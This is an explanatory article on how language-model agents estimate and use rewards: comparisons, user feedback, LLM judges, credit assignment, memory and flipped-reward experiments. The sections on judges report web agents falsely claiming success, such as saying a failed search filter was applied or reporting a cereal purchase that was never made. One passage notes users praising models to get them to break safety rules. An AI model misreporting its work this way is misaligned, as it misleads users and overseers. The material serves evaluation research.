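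The jumping task gives clearer evidence that people can teach the model something a simple score would miss. Many robots learned to lift one leg and push off with the other, which gets them off the ground but doesn't look human. In the first round of one trial, a volunteer passed over a robot that jumped this way and picked one that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. Later robots bent both legs and lowered their upper bodies before jumping. An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), reports that 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the resulting jump to the best one produced without feedback. They compared only one video from each method, so the vote doesn't show how reliably feedback produces a good jump.

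### Networks trained on comparisons

In ICPL, the language model uses comparisons to write a reward function, and a robot then trains on that function for hours. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to adapt to a new task directly from comparisons, without changing their weights or seeing any reward in the context. Like the networks of Laskin and colleagues, these transformers learn from many related tasks and then have to solve a new one of the same kind; they aren't general language models.

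The context contained either step-wise comparisons, which mark the better action in each pair of possible actions, or a trajectory-wise comparison, which marks the better of two whole attempts. A network called ICPO learns from step-wise comparisons by making the preferred actions more likely. A method called ICRG handles whole attempts by first learning a reward for each step, such that the better attempt has the higher total, and then using these estimated rewards for ordinary in-context reinforcement learning.

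The researchers compared these networks with DPT, a similar network that was given the true rewards and learned from examples of the best actions. In the dark room with a hidden goal, DPT usually did best, but the networks given only comparisons matched it when the attempts in the context were good. In the task of moving a robot arm to a target, ICPO consistently beat DPT. The researchers suggest that examples of the best action are less informative when actions can vary continuously.

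Another reason could be that the step-wise comparisons were unusually informative. A program made them, and it tended to prefer the action that would lead to more reward in the long run if the agent then acted optimally. A person comparing two small movements of a robot arm would rarely know which one that was.

People can compare whole attempts more easily, but the networks learned less from these comparisons. On the robot arm task, ICRG still did better than the attempts in its context when those were poor or mediocre. It also did better than a standard algorithm that practiced the new task for 1,000 episodes with true rewards.

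### What choices can't settle

Many reward functions can explain the same choices. In the flight task of Qiu and colleagues, two users who care only about price always pick the same flight, even if one cares more than the other, so no number of choices can distinguish them. Five choices among three flights also have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish all 624 users. Bayes' rule still predicted the user's flight with 81% accuracy because users with similar preferences often want the same flight.

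This ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward function gives the same option the highest reward. Dong and colleagues therefore don't try to recover the true reward. Any reward that ranks the attempts correctly is enough for their method.

But reward functions that rank all the flights so far the same way may rank the next ones differently. An assistant can reduce this risk by offering options that they rank differently. In the earlier example, choosing the cheapest flight, which was also with KLM, raised the probability that the traveler wants KLM only from 50% to 57%. Suppose the assistant had instead offered KLM for $400 and Iberia for $150, and that 90% of people who want KLM but only 10% of people who want a cheap flight would pick KLM. Choosing KLM would then have raised the probability to 90%.

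A ranking also isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three hotels have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one guest and 0, 1 and 10 for another. Both guests rank the hotels in the same order, but if a booking has an equal chance of ending up at the best or the worst hotel, its average reward is 1 for the first guest and 5 for the second. Only the second guest should prefer it to a guaranteed room in the middle hotel. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of a preference from how often a guest's choices vary, but if a guest always picks the same hotel, the choices only indicate that the difference is large.

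Choices also don't show whether any of the options was good. Adding 100 to every reward leaves all the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Someone who picks the least bad of three terrible flights looks just like someone who picks the best of three excellent ones. An assistant that sees only the choice can't tell whether to keep searching, although a remark such as "none of these is great" would show that it should.

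### Thanks, complaints and rephrased requests

In most chats, the user gets only one answer and makes no explicit choice, but the next message may contain implicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise, rephrased requests, complaints, corrections and requests for clarification in two collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS. They labeled 109 conversations by hand. More than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

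Feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models can probably do better, but even the human annotators sometimes disagreed.

Praise can also reward the wrong behavior. In LMSYS, many users praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learned from "Love" reactions to messages. Users often gave these in emotional conversations or as a friendly way to end a chat. A reward based on them partly measures the topic and mood of the conversation, so the system also used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

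Complaints contain more detail, but Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used them for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained Vicuna-7B on the new answers. With the LMSYS chats, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised Vicuna's score on a test of short questions from 6.53 to 6.68. It lowered the score on a test of longer, harder questions from 28.7 to 24.5, below the 26.0 Vicuna scored before this training, possibly because those questions already state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

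Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success without sorting messages into praise and complaints. They measured how the user's next message changes the model's view of its own answer. For each token, they calculated

score = log(probability with the next message in the context) − log(probability without it).

For example, a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. With the objection in the context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of these words falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its score is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations.

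After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five reported measures, including AlpacaEval 2 (from 49.3 to 51.9) and a test of following instructions (from 83.9 to 85.0). Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. The method updates the model's weights to match what the model would do with the user's message in its context. The gains therefore suggest that models can already learn something useful from ordinary user replies in context.

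Polite users are harder to learn from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave a small model 30 tasks a day and each night trained it on the attempts that a separate model had judged successful. The judge saw the request and the user's reaction, but not the result. In a simulated shop, three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the judge had mistaken polite goodbyes, such as "thank you so much for trying", for signs of success.

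Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and goodbyes that the judge classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. For two weeks, four of five runs with the new judge performed close to the level of runs trained on true rewards. They then declined, even though few of the accepted attempts were failures. The cause is uncertain, but clear verdicts were rare, so these runs had only about two successful attempts a day to learn from.

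Better interpretation didn't help when users couldn't see the result. In a customer service test, success depended on changes to a database that the simulated customers never saw. They sincerely thanked the agent for tasks it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. The same false rewards could appear in a model's context, although they wouldn't necessarily do the damage there that they do in training. Kongsilp suggests also watching what customers do later, since a returned product or a canceled booking can reveal a failure that nobody noticed during the conversation.

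## How is reward estimated when a task takes many steps?

A user asks a web agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. In simplified form, the agent's attempt has five steps:

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Open the shop's cereal category |
| 2 | Sort the products by price |
| 3 | Open the page of the cheapest box with a character, Cocoa Puffs |
| 4 | Add it to the cart |
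| 5 | Tell the user that it has found the cereal, and stop |

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a language model judge concluded that an agent had bought cereal and marked the attempt as a success, though the agent never made the purchase.

Long tasks make reward harder to estimate in two ways. The judge has to read the whole trajectory to decide whether the task succeeded, and here the decisive evidence is a missing step. The model also has to work out which steps caused the result (credit assignment). A reward of 0 would be correct for this attempt, but it wouldn't show that steps 1 to 4 were fine and that the agent only stopped too soon.

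### How often are judges right about a whole attempt?

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four models on five sets of web tasks, and experts decided whether each one had succeeded. In a sample where two experts labeled each attempt, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers then tested 12 language model judges. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge approved had failed. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and recognized 83.1% of the successes.

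The published success rates for one set of tasks, WebArena, make it possible to work out how this judge's verdicts compared with the experts':

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 106 | 13 |
| Really failed | 45 | 146 |

The judge's rewards were correct for 252 of 310 attempts, or 81%. Calling every attempt a failure would have been correct 62% of the time. The judge approved 89.1% of the successes and 23.6% of the failures, so J, the measure used earlier for voted rewards, is 0.891 − 0.236 = 0.655. These rewards contain a lot of information, but if a harness kept only the approved attempts as examples, about 30% of those examples would be failures.

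Many of the errors occurred because the judge relied on the agent's own account. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, which the judge also accepted.

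Showing the judge the final web page improved its precision only slightly. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was 60.7% without the page, 64.5% with a screenshot, and 62.1% with both a screenshot and a text description. The small gain is a particular problem when an agent scores itself, because an agent that misreads a page will include the mistake in the record it later grades.

A program can check the outcome instead, but its result is also an estimate. The official rules for these tasks had a precision of 83.8% but identified only 55.9% of the successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that named the right park.

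All of these judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better, although the tasks differ. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared four judges with the majority view of three people on 100 attempts by agents that use tools and images. The strictest judge, a Claude Sonnet model, approved 2 of the 56 failures, and another approved about 10.

Judges still have trouble with long records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that recent judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its working environment. They had more difficulty deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log and work out the combined result.

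### Which steps deserve the credit?

A judge can also grade each step separately. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, the judge has to determine which part of the task each step was meant to advance, whether that part was possible at the time, and whether the step made progress. In the cereal task, adding the box to the cart in step 4 makes progress only if it is the right box, so the grade for that step depends on step 3.

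People don't always agree on what went wrong in a long attempt. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which of 17 kinds of error appeared in agents' attempts at reasoning tasks. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but most kinds of error are absent from most attempts, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47. A language model agreed with the two people slightly more than they agreed with each other (88.0%, with a kappa of 0.54). When errors are classified in this much detail, there may be no clear true reward to compare an estimate with.

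An early result suggested that language models were better at judging progress than at choosing actions. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a language model on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. In the first, GPT-4o chose the actions. In the second, a smaller model picked which of two observations showed more progress. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, then used it to train a separate agent by ordinary reinforcement learning.

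The second approach did much better on everything except the web tasks, where the two performed about equally. In a simple grid world, the learned reward rose when the agent picked up a key and when it opened a locked door, so the separate agent could learn that these steps mattered before the task ended.

The comparison gives the reward approach an advantage, because the separate agent could practice at length while GPT-4o acted without any training. The models also date from 2024, and current ones are far better at acting. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues put the estimated rewards into the acting model's context, its performance didn't change significantly, even though the same kind of reward could train another agent.

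### Reading credit from a change of mind

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the value of each step without asking for a grade. The method, RICL, measures how much a comment written after the attempt changes what the model would do:

1. The model attempts the task, and the environment returns a reward at the end.
2. For each step, a second prompt or a second model, called the reflector, reads what the agent saw, what it did and everything that followed. It then writes a comment on that step.
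3. The harness returns the model to the same situation, this time with the comment in its context.
4. The harness compares the probability of each possible action with and without the comment.

If π₀(a | s) is the original probability of action a in situation s, and π′(a | s) is the probability with the comment, the estimate is

Â(s, a) = β · ln(π′(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) + a constant,

where β sets the scale and the constant is the same for every action in that situation. The result estimates the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the model would do on average. RICL averages the estimates from several attempts. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a similar ratio to learn from users' replies.

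Suppose the cereal agent has just put the box in the cart, and the reflector comments, "The item is in the cart but nobody has ordered it. Check out before reporting back." With β = 1 and leaving out the constant, the estimates might be:

| Action | Probability before | Probability after | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the user and stop | 70% | 15% | −1.54 |
| Check out | 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
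| Keep browsing | 10% | 5% | −0.69 |

If a comment on step 2 only raised the probability of sorting by price from 90% to 92%, the estimate for that action would be 0.02. The large changes at the cart show that the attempt went wrong there.

The paper proves that for any two sets of action probabilities, some reward function exists under which the formula gives the true advantages. Such a function would exist even if the comment were nonsense, so experiments are needed to test whether the estimates fit the real task.

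The main test used a corridor of ten squares with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The task is small enough to calculate the true advantages exactly. RICL needed about 10 attempts to estimate them as accurately as the standard Monte Carlo method did with about 1,000. Monte Carlo only averages the rewards that follow each action, whereas a language model can use what it learned about keys and doors in training. The difference would probably be smaller in environments where the model's general knowledge doesn't help.

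A language model was also asked directly which step of an attempt was critical. Over 1,000 attempts, it identified picking up the key but missed an earlier point where the agent had to head toward the key. That point was critical because this particular model tended to go the wrong way there. RICL found both because it uses the model's own probabilities, which can show where the model is likely to make a mistake.

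So far, everything happens in context and the weights stay fixed. However, the comments in RICL apply to situations the agent has already been through, so the method doesn't by itself improve the next attempt. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks, Llama-3.1-8B chose an expert's action with 7.2% higher accuracy after reading a comment about the same attempt than after reading one from a different attempt. Some of what a model learns from a comment is therefore specific to one situation.

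A second method, RICOL, trains the weights to match the changed probabilities so that the improvement lasts. On four BabyAI tasks, it needed about a tenth as many steps in the environment as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, applied to a language model of similar size. Reflexion, which keeps its comments in the context, also improved quickly but soon leveled off. It wrote one comment per attempt, and these tended to be vague, such as advice to look for chances to move closer to the goal, while RICL's comments named the object and the action.

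RICOL also tolerated errors in the comments. Training still worked when the researchers replaced the comments with simple statements that an action should stay the same or change, and made 30% of them wrong. This result is about training, so it doesn't show that a model reading the same comments in its context would tolerate as many errors.

RICL only estimates how to divide the reward among the steps. The reward itself came from the simulation and was correct. If the reflector had received a judge's verdict that the cereal purchase succeeded, it might well have rated the decision to stop as good, and RICL would then have given the agent's one mistake a positive value. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and a short list of possible actions, such as the six in BabyAI. A web agent has no such list because it can type any text.

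### Memories built from self-judged attempts

A harness can also store lessons from one task as text and put them in the context for later tasks. The weights don't change, but the effect outlasts a single conversation, so a wrong reward does more harm. If the harness records the cereal attempt as a success, the stored lesson might be to report back once the product is in the cart, and the agent may then fail to buy the next thing a user asks for.

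*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) builds such a memory without true rewards. Before each task, the harness retrieves lessons from similar tasks. Afterward, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the harness stores strategies from successes and warnings from failures as new lessons. On WebArena, this memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%.

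On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Wrong guesses made the model worse in the experiments by Monea and colleagues, but those experiments put the raw guesses in the context, while Ouyang and colleagues first turned each failure into advice. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to an older memory method that wasn't designed for them, its success rate dropped from 44.4% to 42.2%.

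The judge correctly assessed 72.7% of the shopping attempts. To see how much its errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with true labels and flipped some of them at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and highest when all of them were.

The flipped labels test only random errors, which are probably easier to tolerate than consistent ones. A real judge that mistakes a full shopping cart for a completed purchase will make the same error every time, so the memory will store the same bad lesson repeatedly.

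*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a long list of short lessons, called a playbook. The model attempts the task with one prompt, draws lessons from the attempt with a second, and decides what to add to the playbook with a third. Each lesson has a count of how often it helped or did harm, but without true labels these counts also depend on the model's own judgement.

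In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai et al., 2025), the model makes five attempts at each of 100 mathematics problems, summarizes them, and writes down why the successful ones did better. It then adds, changes or deletes lessons in a shared library, which it uses on new problems. When the model isn't given the right answers, it judges which attempts were better by comparing them, partly through an informal majority vote.

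Both groups tested their methods with and without true labels. These are the scores in percent, with DeepSeek models except in the first row:

| Method and task | No memory | Memory without true labels | Memory with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, WebArena (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 40.5 | 48.8 | – |
| ACE, AppWorld (using apps through code) | 42.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| ACE, Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
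| ACE, FiNER (labeling financial data) | 70.7 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| ACE, FiNER, learning during the test | 70.7 | 67.3 | 76.7 |
| Training-Free GRPO, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Training-Free GRPO, AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| Training-Free GRPO, 51 web searches | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.6 |

True labels added only about two points on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The agent sees whether its code runs, so the environment supplies much of the feedback that is missing without labels. With GPT-5.1, ACE scored slightly higher without labels (61.3%) than with them (60.2%).

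In FiNER, by contrast, the model gives each item one of 139 labels, and nothing afterward shows whether the label was right. Without true labels, ACE gained almost nothing from practice on separate examples, and it lost 3.4 points when it learned during the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading signals had polluted the playbook. However, GPT-5.1 still gained 1.7 points in the same setting.

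In mathematics, most of the benefit disappeared without the right answers, with the gain on AIME 2025 falling from 5.4 points to 1.0. This seems closer to evidence against the method's robustness, though Cai and colleagues present it as evidence for it. The model did use its attempts in some way, because lessons it wrote without making any attempts lowered the scores slightly. On the web searches, using true labels instead of none changed the result by only one task out of 51, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion either way.

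Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the lessons themselves are bad. On FiNER, they told the model that draws lessons to write harmful ones at regular intervals:

| How often the lesson was deliberately harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 78.3% |
| Every tenth step | 77.0% |
| Every fifth step | 76.1% |
| Every step | 66.7% |
| (No playbook) | 70.7% |

A playbook with many good lessons can apparently tolerate some bad ones. But the steps between the sabotaged ones used true labels, so the test measures how well correct lessons outweigh occasional sabotage. Someone without labels doesn't have that supply of correct lessons. Cai and colleagues report no comparable test with a judge that makes mistakes.

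### When nobody states the goal

The cereal agent at least knew what the user wanted. Players of *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, get no instructions. A player sees a grid of colored cells, can take a few actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. It has to form a hypothesis about the goal before it can estimate whether a move was good.

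At launch, people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results he quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

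A player is unlikely to get such scores without working out what most of the games require, so current models can infer an unstated goal from experience, at least in games that people also find solvable. The scores don't measure this ability separately, because a model that has the right goal can still lose points by misreading the grid, exploring too little, forgetting what it has tried or planning badly. Scores can also depend heavily on the code around the model, as Astra's 30-point difference between setups shows.

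The games also provide a true but rare reward. When the player completes a level, the next one begins, which confirms that its last actions achieved the goal. An agent guessing what a user wants in an essay gets no such confirmation. To isolate goal inference, researchers could compare the same model's scores with and without a written statement of the goal. Removing the signal that a level is complete would be a harder test, because the model would have to recognize success by itself.

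## Does it matter whether the reward in the context is correct?

Estimating a reward well is worth the effort only if the estimate changes what the model does next. Song and colleagues think it does. In their view, a language model that sees its past attempts and scores acts to raise the score, as a reinforcement learning algorithm would. Kwon and colleagues later argued that the model mostly imitates the attempts and makes little use of the scores.

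One way to test this is to swap the high and low scores. A model that maximizes reward should then get worse, because it will repeat its failures and avoid its successes. A model that only imitates should do about as well as before.

### Flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon and colleagues took 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each Python problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times, with up to ten of its earlier attempts in the context. The researchers compared four versions of the reward:

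- True: the real score.
- Flipped: the highest possible score plus the lowest, minus the real one. A program that passes 90% of its tests gets 0.1.
- Random: a value drawn at random from the range of scores that actually occurred.
- Missing: the attempts alone, without scores.

In all four versions, the model did clearly better than when it made each attempt with an empty context, and the four curves stayed close together. On the Python problems, the model did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B on ScienceWorld gave similar results.

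The table shows how much better the model's final score was with true rewards, in points on a scale of 100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Tasks | True compared with random | True compared with missing |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | 3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | 2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | 1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | 2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the ranges are wide. A gain of 13 points from true rewards on HumanEval+ would still fit the data, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect, though it makes a very large one unlikely.

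Leaving out the scores in ScienceWorld doesn't remove all the feedback. The attempts still contain the simulation's replies, including error messages for commands it didn't recognize.

The form of the reward made some difference. In another ScienceWorld run, the harness replaced each number with one of four verdicts, from "failure" to "success". True verdicts worked about as well as true numbers, but flipped verdicts did noticeably worse. Qwen3.5-9B may therefore have trouble interpreting the numbers, which can range from −100 to 100 in ScienceWorld.

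### Why only 14 of 360 cases were sensitive to the reward

In the first experiment, the model collected different attempts under each version of the reward, so the scores weren't the only difference between the contexts. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with fixed attempts. They drew five attempts at each problem and showed the same five with true, flipped or random rewards. Six models worked on 30 problems from each of the two Python sets, which makes 360 pairs of a model and a problem:

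| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| True rewards gave no improvement over an empty context | 213 |
| True rewards gave an improvement, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 |
| True rewards did better than an empty context, random rewards and flipped rewards | 14 |

This is weaker evidence that rewards don't matter than it seems, because a tie counts against the reward. If a model always solves a problem after seeing the five attempts, whatever their scores, the pair goes in the second row.

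Ties probably explain most of the low count. If the rewards had no effect and no two results were equal, true rewards would beat both random and flipped ones by luck in at least a third (49) of the 147 pairs that improved. They did so in 14. Unless true rewards did harm, many of the results must have been equal, and a problem on which every version gets the same result can't show whether the model uses rewards.

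The same classification gave a different result in the first experiment, where the attempts accumulated. About half of the improvements on MBPP+ counted as sensitive to the reward, the highest share of the three sets of tasks.

### How much does a score change what the model copies?

Kwon and colleagues also measured the effect of each attempt more directly. They put ten attempts at a problem, M, in the context of Qwen3.5-9B and calculated how likely the model was to write one of them, τ, again. Then they removed τ from the context and repeated the calculation. The difference is the leave-one-out measure:

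Δ = log π(τ | q, M) − log π(τ | q, M without τ),

where q is the problem and both terms are averages per token.

With no rewards in the context, Δ was 0.416 for the worst of the ten attempts and 0.162 for the best. A value of 0.416 means that showing the attempt made its tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average (e^0.416 ≈ 1.52). The effect may be larger for the worst attempt because the model is less likely to write it unprompted, which leaves more room for an increase.

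True rewards lowered Δ for the worst attempt to 0.360 and raised it for the best to 0.173. Flipping the reward of only the attempt in question had the opposite effect, giving 0.474 for the worst and 0.145 for the best. These changes all go in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, so the reward in the context does affect the model.

Adding a reward changed the result by at most 0.058, which is 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt (0.416). Kwon and colleagues conclude that seeing an attempt matters far more than seeing its score. However, the 14% comes from comparing a reward with no reward. To test whether the reward's correctness matters, we should compare true rewards with flipped ones. For the worst attempt, the results differ by 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing it.

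The researchers then let the model write programs and counted how often it reproduced the worst or the best attempt, ignoring differences in layout:

| What the context holds | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
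| True rewards, this attempt first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| True rewards, this attempt last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, five extra copies of this attempt | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| True rewards, and the model writes a short thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

For the best attempt, the reward seems to matter more here than in the leave-one-out measure. Showing the attempt raised how often the model produced it by 0.7 percentage points, and adding true rewards raised this by another 1.2. Without rewards, the model copied the worst attempt more often than the best; with true rewards, it copied the best more often. But differences of about a point aren't reliable, because the paper gives no margins of error for these rates and its appendix lists some of them differently, for example 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with a flipped reward.

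Position had a much clearer effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the appendix), although its text and score stayed the same. Moving the worst attempt to the end hardly changed anything, so the model wasn't just copying whatever came last. It may have used the true rewards to tell the two attempts apart, or recognized the better program without them. Putting the best attempt last with a flipped reward would help separate these explanations, but none of the published variants does this.

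The model seems to make more use of what it knows about the attempts when it can reason in writing. In the last row, where it could do so, it copied the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst.

It was difficult to stop the model from copying earlier attempts. When it saw ten attempts with their true rewards, 30.5% of its programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the problem. Setting every reward to 0 lowered the share to about 27%, and telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction left it at about 30%. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what was going wrong, as in Reflexion, lowered it to about 12%.

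### Scrambled attempts

If the scores contribute so little, something in the attempts themselves must help. To find out what, Kwon and colleagues filled the context with ten attempts of different kinds and measured the average reward of the model's next attempt:

| Attempts in the context | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from a full ICRL run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
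| The same, with the middle steps in random order | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, with pieces of different attempts mixed together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a random token that breaks the code | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or pieces of code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Scrambling the attempts made no clear difference. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the attempts' surface form and relevance to the task, not on whether they make sense. Attempts from a full in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) run were also no better than independent ones, so the learning process hadn't produced a more useful set of examples.

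However, the scrambled attempts contained a lot of useful content. In one example, the task was to compute Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. The scrambled program doesn't run because it uses a variable before defining it, but it describes the task, builds a triangle of numbers and includes most of the lines a correct solution needs. A model that can write Python could work out the right approach from it.

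The comparison also lacks a run with an empty context, so it doesn't show how much the intact attempts helped. If they helped very little, scrambling them could do little damage. In ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as those from the ICRL run (−43.0 and −42.2), which doesn't fit the conclusion that attempts have to come from the same task.

### Wrong labels in ordinary in-context learning

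Kwon and colleagues see their results as a new case of an older finding about few-shot prompts, which contain labeled examples instead of attempts with rewards. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested 12 models on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, giving them 16 examples of each task. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points.

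Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences typically lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The models could already judge reviews to some extent, so the examples mainly showed them what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from.

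This finding doesn't hold for all models. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the examples, so positive reviews were labeled negative and negative ones positive. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, while large ones followed the examples. Measured against the real labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to adopt flipped labels. With every label flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but the accuracy of its instruction-trained versions didn't fall clearly below 50%.

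Small models still have this limitation. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that on two sets of film reviews, their answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time. This is about what guessing between two labels would give, so the models had stopped giving their usual answers without learning to give the flipped ones.

Random labels do little harm only if they vary. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed six small models eight descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat". The models then called almost every dog a cat, and their accuracy on dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were five different meaningless words, the models gave 42% to 67% of the probability to those words and almost none to "dog". They treated the labels in the context as the complete list of possible answers. A harness that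 keeps only majority-vote winners could have a similar effect, because the context would then contain only one answer to each question.

Labels and rewards are only partly comparable. A model can use a label by copying it, since the label is itself an answer, but a reward only rates an answer, so using a low one means not copying the text next to it. This may be why zero rewards and instructions not to repeat had so little effect on copying.

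### Evidence that models do use the reward

Song and colleagues tried to find a task that a model can't solve from what it already knows. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 research papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version.

The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. ICRL prompting kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59. If the score counts matching words, 0.44 means the model found 88 words of a 200-word abstract, and 0.59 means it found 118. The reward was the model's only source of information about the real abstract besides the title, so this improvement is the best evidence that a general language model can learn from numbers in its context.

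ROUGE-recall favors long texts, since more words give more chances of a match, and Song and colleagues don't mention a length limit. If the abstracts grew longer as the context filled up, the score could have risen without the model using the reward. A run with random or missing rewards would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report one. The reward was also computed from the real abstract, so the test doesn't show what a model can do with an estimated reward.

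Song and colleagues set all the rewards to 0 in Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld. They report that performance dropped, though they show this only as curves. But setting a reward to 0 is different from removing it. In Game of 24, a 0 means that the remaining numbers can't make 24, so the zeros falsely marked every promising first step as hopeless. The drop suggests that the rewards affect the model's performance, but it doesn't show how much better the model does with true rewards than with none.

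The researchers also looked for the effect of rewards inside Qwen3-32B by examining its attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They took 100 writing tasks with five attempts each and randomly labeled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10. They then measured how much attention each of 2,048 heads gave to the text of each attempt, compared with a prompt in which every reward was 1.

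Attention was significantly correlated with the reward in 597 of the heads (29.1%), compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among the correlated heads, 249 attended more to attempts with high rewards and 348 to attempts with low ones. The quality of the writing can't explain this pattern because the reward labels were random.

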